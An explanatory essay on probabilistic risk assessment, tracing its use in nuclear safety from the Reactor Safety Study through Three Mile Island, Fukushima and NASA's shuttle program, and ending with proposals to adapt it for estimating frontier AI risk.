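# Probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear safety as a model for frontier AI risk

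## How probabilistic risk assessment works and what the Reactor Safety Study did with it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the risk of accidents that are too rare to assess from past cases alone. Analysts list the scenarios in which a system could do serious harm, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and combine them into an estimate of risk. The method was first tried at full scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, and has since become routine in the nuclear industry. Since 2025, several groups have proposed adapting it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. How well it could transfer depends on the data and understanding it requires, which its use on reactors illustrates.

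PRA grew out of a lack of data on serious reactor accidents. By the mid-1970s, about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States, and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. Analysts therefore couldn't calculate the risk from past accidents, the way an insurer can calculate the risk of driving from last year's deaths. They had to build up an estimate from the reactor's parts.

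The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of nuclear power, had earlier asked a different question, which was how much damage a reactor accident could do. In the 1950s Congress was considering a law under which the government would help compensate the public after such an accident, and it needed to know how much that could cost. WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, put an upper limit on the damage. It gave little attention to probability because no commercial plant was yet operating and engineers had no well-developed way to predict how often a complicated system would fail. An upper limit is useful for planning compensation, but much less useful for deciding whether a reactor is more dangerous than a dam, since anyone can imagine a terrible accident at either.

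### Three questions

Two engineering consultants later gave PRA its standard definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

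R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to represent risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They disliked the common formula in which risk is probability times consequence. That formula equates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people with one certain death, and few people would treat the two alike.

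They also distinguished two ideas that usually share a name: frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and probability, which is a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure about a frequency can therefore express that doubt as a probability distribution over it, which is how nuclear PRAs normally report their results. They answered the complaint that rare accidents leave too little data for this by saying that without data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

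A harder complaint concerns completeness, the degree to which the scenarios in an assessment cover all the ways serious harm could happen. Any list is finite, so a critic can always worry about what the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method but denied that it counts against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They proposed adding a category labelled "other" to the list and estimating its probability. They noted that one piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet. This surely counts for something when a technology has thousands of years of accumulated operation, but for very little when it is new. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) includes completeness in the definition, with a small *c* after the set of triplets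 to show that it contains all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts find the scenarios and their probabilities with two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe. Analysts usually assign this event a frequency per year. The tree then forks at each safeguard, with one branch for the safeguard working and another for it failing. Each path from start to end is one accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

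A simplified tree from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission study starts with a large pipe break and then considers four safeguards in order: electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and the building itself. Each safeguard can work or fail, which gives 16 sequences. But none of the other systems can run without electricity, so the analyst removes the forks that follow a power failure, which are about half the tree. This can change the result a great deal, because a sequence whose probability looked like the product of several small probabilities may need only one failure.

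The event tree needs a failure probability at every fork, but whole safety systems fail too rarely for analysts to estimate one directly. They therefore draw a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. For example, a plant's safety equipment loses the electric power it needs if either the alternating current that drives it or the direct current that controls the switches fails. An OR gate joins these two failures, and if each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so an AND gate joins those failures, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. The analysts continue down the tree until they reach events with enough of a record to estimate their probabilities, such as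 pump failures, valve failures and human errors.

A full fault tree is too large to read easily, so analysts reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that is just enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree. The power example has two, the loss of direct current alone and the loss of both the grid and the diesels. Losing direct current and the grid would also cut the power, but that pair is not minimal because losing direct current is enough. When the probabilities are small, adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives a close approximation to the probability of the top event.

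### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can then save the core, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year, is then 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps together, such as a technician leaving both valves shut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, so testing the pumps separately would not reveal the problem. But that 0.01 now consists of 0.009 from causes that affect only that pump and 0.001 from shared causes. The probability that both fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108. The core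 damage frequency rises about elevenfold, to roughly 1 in 925,000 per year.

| What happens after the pipe breaks | Outcome | Frequency per year, independent pumps | Frequency per year, one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pump works | Core safe | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| First pump fails, second works | Core safe | 0.0000099 | 0.0000089 |
| Both pumps fail | Core damage | 0.0000001 | 0.0000011 |

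The shared cause is a minimal cut set with a single member, and it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the core damage frequency. Adding a third pump would cut that frequency a hundredfold if the pumps failed independently, but only by about 7 percent if the shared cause disables all three.

### How the study worked

The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make such an estimate for real plants. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) describes a March 1972 meeting between Rasmussen and Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, and calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components. Work began that summer under Rasmussen, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it day to day. The study took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about four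 million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over as sponsor when it was created in January 1975 and published the final report that October.

In its August 1972 instructions for the study, the AEC warned that existing knowledge would probably not allow a complete analysis of low-probability accidents. Earlier calculations of this kind had produced failure probabilities so small that they contradicted common experience, partly because analysts had counted only hardware failures. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, Rasmussen's team began with fault trees as its main tool, found that they handled dependencies between a reactor's safety systems poorly, and added event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees used in business schools.

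The team studied two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 was a 788-megawatt pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. Peach Bottom Unit 2 was a 1,065-megawatt boiling water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam in the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operation. The team then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980, arguing that newer designs would, if anything, be safer.

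The team next needed failure rates for components. US reactors had too little operating experience to give reliable rates for most of them, so the team took most of its figures from other industries, such as coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical works, which use similar pumps and valves for similar jobs. It checked these figures against nuclear incident reports, mainly from 1972 and 1973. Where an accident would expose a part to radiation or hot steam, specialists raised the failure rate and widened its error band. Even before this, the bands typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100 from top to bottom. A computer program drew repeated random samples from the bands to find the uncertainty in each system's failure probability.

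Data on human error were even scarcer, and the team acknowledged using some subjective judgment to estimate error rates. These estimates mattered because human error and the testing and maintenance of equipment were important contributors to failure in roughly half the safety systems. After some pipe breaks at Surry, for example, operators would have to realign the emergency cooling system by hand partway through the accident, and the system's failure probability depended largely on the chance that they would do it incorrectly.

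The team regarded common-cause failures, which it called common mode failures, as the most uncertain part of the work. One accident sequence at Surry shows the kind of dependency it was looking for. The expected rate of losing outside power was about 0.2 times a year. The backup supply of water to the steam generators would fail about 4 times in 100,000 with outside power and 15 times in 100,000 without it, because some of the pumps then relied on the diesel generators, and Surry shared one of its diesels with the reactor next door. The chance of failing to restore outside power within about an hour was 0.2, so the frequency of the whole sequence was 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or 6 in a million per year. An analyst who missed the dependency would have got a figure almost four times too low.

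Another case involved two valves in series that kept high-pressure reactor water out of piping built for much lower pressure. If one valve stuck open, nobody would know, and the plant would depend on the other alone. The team put the frequency of the resulting accident at about 4 in a million per year. That is small compared with the total for core melt, but the water would escape outside the containment building, so this accident dominated the risk of the larger releases. The team calculated that testing the valves monthly would make the accident about 20 times less likely. Findings like this are arguably the method's most useful product, since an operator can act on them whether or not the total is right.

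To estimate the harm to people, the team sorted core-melt and lesser accidents by the size and type of their release, with nine categories for the pressurized water reactor and five for the boiling water reactor. For each category, it calculated how much of 54 radioactive isotopes would escape. It then combined the releases with hourly weather records from six typical sites, census figures for people living around 68 reactor sites, and a model based on past evacuations in the United States. This produced 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The team calculated the probability of each combination by multiplying the probabilities of its three parts, which it argued were close enough to independent.

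### What the study found

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. For 100 reactors, the estimate implies a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The per-reactor estimate was far higher than the one in a million that people in the field had often quoted. Safety analysts had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. In the pressurized water reactor, however, breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed about seven times as much to the chance of a core melt as large breaks did, mostly because they were ten times as likely to occur.

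Operating experience could only partly support this estimate. Commercial and military power reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggests a rate below about 1 in 1,000 per year. The estimate is 20 times lower, and readers had to rely mainly on the trees and the failure rates to judge whether that further reduction was justified.

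The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, and that only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people. The worst accident it calculated would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The executive summary compared reactor accidents with other hazards. Among 100 reactors, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same rate as for a meteorite striking a US population center. Fires would kill that many once in 200 years, earthquakes once in 50 and hurricanes once in 25. A person living in the general vicinity of a reactor would have a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The average American's yearly chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million from lightning.

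The meteorite comparison counts only deaths within about a year of the accident. Rasmussen's team had no matching long-term figures for fires or dam failures, so it reported delayed cancers separately from the charts. It estimated that the worst accident would cause about 1,500 cancer deaths a year, most of them between 10 and 40 years afterward. That adds up to about 45,000 over three decades, many times the early toll, though spread among 10 million people who would suffer about 17,000 fatal cancers a year anyway. The summary also gave its probabilities an error band of only a factor of five either way, which a review committee soon criticized. The team did not say how much risk the public should accept.

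The Reactor Safety Study concedes that there is "no way of proving" that the analysts had considered every accident sequence. The team was still confident in its coverage, mostly for physical reasons. It had located every significant source of radioactivity in the plant, and engineers had studied for many years how fuel can overheat. A large release could happen only if fuel melted, so the team could work backward from melting fuel instead of trying to imagine every way an accident could start. The study left sabotage out of its numbers because the team found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

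The team had judged, without calculating, that electrical fires contributed little to the risk. Before the report was finished, a large cable fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant tested that judgment. The team then analyzed the fire as it had actually happened and estimated that fires might add about 20 percent to the core-melt frequency. That increase fell within the study's error band, and the team let its original judgment stand, while acknowledging that a conclusion drawn from one fire might have limited application.

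### The three levels of a nuclear PRA

Nuclear analysts now divide a PRA into three levels, which follow the order of Rasmussen's calculation. A Level 1 PRA estimates the core damage frequency. A Level 2 PRA also estimates the size and timing of radioactive releases from the containment building, and a Level 3 PRA adds deaths, injuries and economic losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2016 guide for the public, explains that the estimates become less precise at each level. Engineers understand a plant's protective systems well, so the uncertainties at Level 1 are relatively small. Level 2 depends on how violently steam and water escape and on how the containment building responds, and Level 3 also depends on the wind. According to the National Research Council, every operating US plant had a PRA in 2014, but most were Level 1 with some elements of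 Level 2, and the few Level 3 PRAs were generally out of date.

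## What the Lewis Committee and later nuclear and space use showed

In March 1977 Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the Reactor Safety Study. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400* that the Commission offered a technical review instead. It appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the method was sound and regulators should use it more, but that nobody should rely uncritically on the study's estimates of absolute risk.

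### What the committee endorsed

The committee defended event trees and fault trees almost as a matter of logic. A tree of AND and OR gates only records how some events lead to others, so it made little sense to call the approach fundamentally flawed. Analysts could still apply it badly if they lacked adequate data, a detailed understanding of the engineering, or a sound way of choosing which of perhaps billions of possible sequences to study. Trees are also poorly suited to events that vary by degree, such as a valve leaking instead of sticking open or shut, or fires of different sizes.

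Lewis and colleagues had the most confidence in comparisons between accident sequences. The study had found that small pipe breaks, human errors and transients (upsets in normal operation, such as a loss of feedwater) contributed heavily to the risk. The committee complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not yet reflect this. It wanted the Commission to use PRA to set research and inspection priorities, reexamine old rules and evaluate new designs. Where data were poor, analysts could still trace the sequences, but they should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify".

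The committee also accepted subjective probabilities, which many critics had attacked as mere opinion. It cited horse racing, where the final odds come from the opinions of experienced people and closely match the results over time. Rasmussen's team had used judgment for individual steps rather than guessing the probability of a core melt directly. The committee worried mainly about judgments with no experience behind them, such as the chance that a reactor's pressure vessel would burst. It also approved of the study's decision to leave out sabotage.

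One committee member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish. His doubt is serious because commercial reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years, while the study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

### What it faulted

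The committee was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, which the study gave as a factor of five in either direction, but could not say by how much. It also could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Operators' ability to improvise in an emergency would make the true risk lower than the estimate, while common-cause failures that the study had treated inadequately would make it higher.

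Its harshest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion, which the team took as its lower bound. For its upper bound, it assumed that 1 percent of single failures have a cause that disables all three, which gives 1 in a million. It then took the geometric mean of the two bounds:

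√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The result, one in a billion, is the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds gives about one in two million, roughly 500 times as much. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing justified using the logarithmic midpoint.

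Such a shared failure had meanwhile happened at a German reactor. The new relays in its emergency shutdown circuit would not open when the current was cut off, because their plastic coating had not cured properly. Commission staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the shutdown system would be unavailable about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed. That was four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

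The study's analysis of the 1975 Browns Ferry fire had a different flaw. Four of the plant's relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours, and Rasmussen's team calculated a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. The calculation treated the time of failure as random, but the valves failed because operators had used up the compressed air in the shared tank that powered them. The committee pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next. The committee wasn't convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study had concluded. The earthquake calculation also used the geometric mean, and it neglected the number of different pairs of safety systems that could fail together.

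The committee thought it impossible to list every accident sequence, so it asked only whether the study had missed any that would at least double the risk. Some members were reassured that none had turned up in the three years since publication, while others felt a "nagging uncertainty" that one would. For common-cause failures, the committee recommended defending plants directly against initiating events such as fires, earthquakes, massive electrical failures, floods and tsunamis.

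The study was also very hard to check. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and reviewers who tried to follow a calculation had to go from one appendix to another. One company told the committee it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. The team had defended fault trees with a chart of 50 failure rates that it had predicted to within a factor of four. The committee noted that these were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depended on a single component. The chart was therefore almost no evidence that fault trees could predict failure rates for a reactor.

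Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most harshly. They called it a poor description of the study, written for the public in a generally soothing tone. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the study team to label the deaths in its charts as early deaths, because the charts left out delayed cancers, but the team had not done so.

### Other critics and the regulator's response

A study group of the American Physical Society, also led by Lewis, had reviewed the 1974 draft. The group lacked confidence in the absolute probabilities and objected that the draft counted too few delayed cancers, largely because it neglected long-term exposure to contaminated ground. The final version raised the cancer estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, published a long critique in 1977 and later accused Rasmussen's team of dishonesty. The charge rested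 on internal memos about quality control in plant construction, which included the option of collecting only evidence that quality control was adequate. The Lewis Committee strongly disapproved of anyone considering this option, but rejected the charge because it found that the memo writer had recommended an honest audit instead. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the committee's report.

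The nuclear industry's reviewers thought the study had instead overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund. It concluded that the overstatement was most likely a factor of 12, but also that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. These reviewers thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen did, yet they agreed that his team had been overconfident. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

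On January 18, 1979, ten weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the Commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the committee's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to send a copy of the Lewis report with every copy of the study. Newspapers mostly reported that the Commission had withdrawn its endorsement.

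### Three Mile Island

In the early morning of March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps started but delivered no water, because workers had left valves shut on both of their lines. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, though the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped while the operators, who thought the system had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

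The Reactor Safety Study had identified most of the elements of the Three Mile Island accident. The accident began with a transient, became a small loss of coolant and depended on human error at several points. Six months earlier, the Lewis Committee had named all three as neglected priorities. The study had largely missed the possibility that operators would misunderstand the situation and turn down a safety system that was working. Its human-error estimates mostly covered skipped or wrongly performed steps. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators "might make matters much worse during an accident" in ways that are hard to analyze. The plant also came from a different manufacturer than Surry, one of the two reactors the study had analyzed, and its design made the relief valve open more readily. Rasmussen's team had extended its results from those two reactors to 98 others without estimating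 how much uncertainty this added.

The accident is weaker evidence about the study's overall estimate. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 1 in 40 at the study's central estimate of 1 per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 1 in 7 at its upper bound of 1 per 3,300. This is a reason to suspect the central estimate was too low, but a single accident can't show by how much.

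Udall also asked the government's reactor safety advisers what probability the study's methods would have given two earlier incidents, at the Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco plants. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied that the probability of a sequence that has already happened is "ill-defined". Lewis's committee had made a similar point using the example of bridge. Every hand of 13 cards has a probability of about 1 in 635 billion, so being improbable doesn't make a hand remarkable. An accident described in enough detail will likewise look nearly impossible, and its calculated probability depends on how broadly the analyst defines the event.

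Counting near-accidents is a more useful check because they are much more common than accidents. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Commission searched 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors to severe accidents, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Analysts can check whether such a list and their trees show the same weaknesses.

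Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis Committee, later judged the Reactor Safety Study more favorably. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, he said that it had captured all the important sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He attributed its errors to a shortage of data and experiments.

### How NUREG-1150 handled uncertainty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. This time the Commission published a draft in 1987, substantially changed the analysis and text after outside criticism, and issued a second draft in 1989 for two more peer reviews. The final version appeared in 1990.

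The analysts used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists where data are scarce. Panels studied the same evidence, received training in expressing uncertainty, and gave probability distributions for quantities such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. The analysts recorded the experts' reasons and combined their distributions. They then used repeated sampling, as in the Reactor Safety Study, to carry uncertainty about an early step through to the final result. For accidents starting inside the plant at Surry, the mean core damage frequency was about 4 in 100,000 per year, with a 90 percent range of about 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. For earthquakes, where two groups of specialists disagreed, the study reported both sets of results. This was a clear improvement on taking the geometric mean of two bounds.

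The ranges could cover only the questions the analysts had asked the experts. They also didn't make the work easy for outsiders to check. About a decade later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety advisers acknowledged that a critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists had to work from summaries, without access to the plants' PRAs.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within an hour, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site, which was prepared for one of about 6 meters. The flood left one working diesel generator for six reactors and knocked out most of the batteries and switchgear, and three reactors melted down.

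Analysts had long known that losing all power could melt a core. The Reactor Safety Study had identified such a blackout as an important sequence, and the Commission issued a rule on it in 1988. At Fukushima, analysts mainly missed the initiating event. PRAs for Japanese plants dealt mostly with failures that began inside the plant, and the operator had not completed one that covered tsunamis. An analyst who treated the loss of the grid and the loss of the diesels as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities and underestimated the chance of losing both, because one earthquake caused both losses. Analysts could have imagined such an event, since tsunamis had been on the Lewis Committee's list 33 years earlier.

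PRAs in Japan and elsewhere also usually considered one reactor at a time. If three reactors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a year and are independent, the chance that all three melt in the same year is 1 in 8 trillion. But the reactors at Fukushima shared a coastal site and a limited emergency crew, and explosions at two of them damaged cables, hoses and fire engines that workers needed at the others. Core damage frequency is calculated per reactor, so it can't represent these dependencies.

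Shared causes also complicate the historical record. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and each of the three Fukushima reactors gives one core melt in about 2,900 reactor-years, while counting Fukushima as a single accident gives one in about 4,800. Both rates are well above the Reactor Safety Study's central estimate, though that estimate was for American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different from theirs.

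### Missiles, Apollo and the Shuttle

Fault trees came to the nuclear industry from aerospace, where engineers had used them in the 1960s on the Minuteman nuclear missile. NASA also used fault trees during the Apollo program but, by its own later account, largely avoided numerical estimates of risk until after the Challenger accident in 1986. An early calculation of the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely had given a discouragingly low figure. The agency instead listed the ways each part could fail and how serious each failure would be. This difference between using fault trees and estimating risk numerically explains most of the conflict between accounts that say PRA gained prominence during Apollo and those that say NASA turned away from it then. Bartel likewise reports that NASA found the numbers from its fault trees too uncertain and backed away at about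 the time the nuclear industry took them up, a coincidence that critics of nuclear power used to their advantage.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. The managers' figure didn't come from a PRA, so it is evidence against estimates made without one, although the engineers came much closer without a full PRA.

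NASA then returned to PRA. A 1995 assessment put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 145 per flight, and by the end of the program the estimate was about 1 in 90. The program flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 loss per 68 flights. The table shows how well each estimate fits that record if the risk stayed constant.

| Estimate of the risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
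|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| 1995 PRA, 1 in 145 | 0.9 | 24 percent |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39 percent |
| Final PRA, 1 in 90 | 1.5 | 44 percent |

The record rules out the managers' figure but doesn't distinguish between the other three. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The risk wasn't constant, though, because NASA changed the shuttle after each accident. Its analysts later estimated the risk of the early flights at roughly 1 in 10. That estimate and the final one drew on what NASA had learned from the accidents, so the record is not an independent test of them.

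Even a much longer record would test only the overall risk estimate. An assessment could overrate the danger from the engines, overlook the wing, where falling foam fatally damaged Columbia, and still arrive at 1 in 90. To check the scenarios, analysts need records of smaller failures. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had records of hot gas damaging the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and before the Columbia accident, it had records of foam striking the shuttle on many flights.

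## The case for assessing frontier AI this way

Frontier AI developers mostly manage catastrophic risk with if-then rules. They test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and add safeguards if it crosses a capability threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that a capability is only a source of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, how often they try, whom they target and what defenses they meet.

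The radioactivity in a reactor's core is a source of risk that engineers can measure well, but adding a second cooling pump doesn't change it. An analyst who measured only the core couldn't say how much the pump helps or whether the plant needs a third. In a roughly similar way, a filter that blocks malicious requests doesn't change a model's hacking skill. A developer can repeat the test of that skill with the filter on to learn how often the filter fails, but still won't know how much harm it prevents or whether that is enough.

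Capability tests also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because failing to draw out a capability doesn't show that the model lacks it, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Tests also tend to measure capabilities one at a time, though two that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

Proponents think numerical risk estimates would help in three ways. Regulators could set limits on risk itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once per billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modelers have to find out why, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome.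 Finally, experts who disagree about the total risk can find which step of the estimate they disagree on.

### Scanning for hazards

Wisakanto's team, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, puts breadth ahead of precision. It prefers "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Rasmussen's team could work backward from melting fuel. General-purpose AI has no single equivalent, so assessors work through a taxonomy with four main categories:

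- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biology
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature that it could harm

Assessors imagine each listed feature at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people rely on it to do. Deeper assessments also examine pairs of features.

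Assessors then trace a pathway from the feature to the harm, forward as in an event tree or backward as in a fault tree. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. Its small errors add up as it diagnoses more patients, other hospitals adopt similar models, and doctors come to depend on them. This is essentially a common-cause failure, since a second opinion from another hospital is no longer an independent check.

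To estimate how likely a pathway is, assessors multiply the conditional probabilities of its steps. A simplified version is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The evidence rarely supports precise figures, so assessors choose from nine likelihood levels, most spanning a factor of ten, and six severity levels. A lookup table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The excerpt below measures severity in deaths, but the framework also has scales for money, jobs and other kinds of harm.

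| Deaths, at least | Likelihood above 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 700 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3.5 million | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 500 million | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Using bands avoids false precision, but multiplying them increases the uncertainty. If assessors can only place the probability of each of three steps within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, which covers three likelihood levels.

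The final report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of features, and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that averaging the most dangerous pathways with milder ones would understate the danger. For the same reason, if assessors still disagree after discussion, they use the highest estimate.

This is a good reason to reject an average, but it doesn't rule out a sum, which is how a nuclear PRA calculates core damage frequency. A sum would be hard to defend here for other reasons. The scenarios are a sample, and the taxonomy's categories overlap on purpose, so adding them up would count some harms twice and miss others. The total would also grow with the number of scenarios the assessors wrote down. And the risk levels are closer to ranks than to quantities, so adding them wouldn't give a meaningful total.

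Still, the maximum doesn't reflect how many dangerous pathways there are. Suppose ten independent scenarios could each kill 700 people, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of happening. Each scenario gets a 5, and so does the system as a whole. But the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 50, which the same table would rate as a 6. The framework also counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the problem, but a regulator who looked only at the overall level would miss it.

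### Multiplying four factors

The research organization SaferAI published a narrower and more numerical method in December 2025. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. The method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
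2. Break each one into the four factors.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI assistance.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that serve as indirect evidence for the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise. The resulting increase in risk is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates.

The table shows how the factors combine, with invented numbers.

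| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 | 23 percent |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 | 26 percent |
| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.04 | × 2 | 39 percent |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | × 1.25 | 12 percent |
| Expected harm per year | $2 million | $12 million | × 6 | 100 percent |

The risk rises sixfold even though no factor more than doubles. An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would have estimated the new risk at $4 million. The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply, so their logarithms can be added. The chance of success, for example, accounts for log 2 ÷ log 6, or 39 percent.

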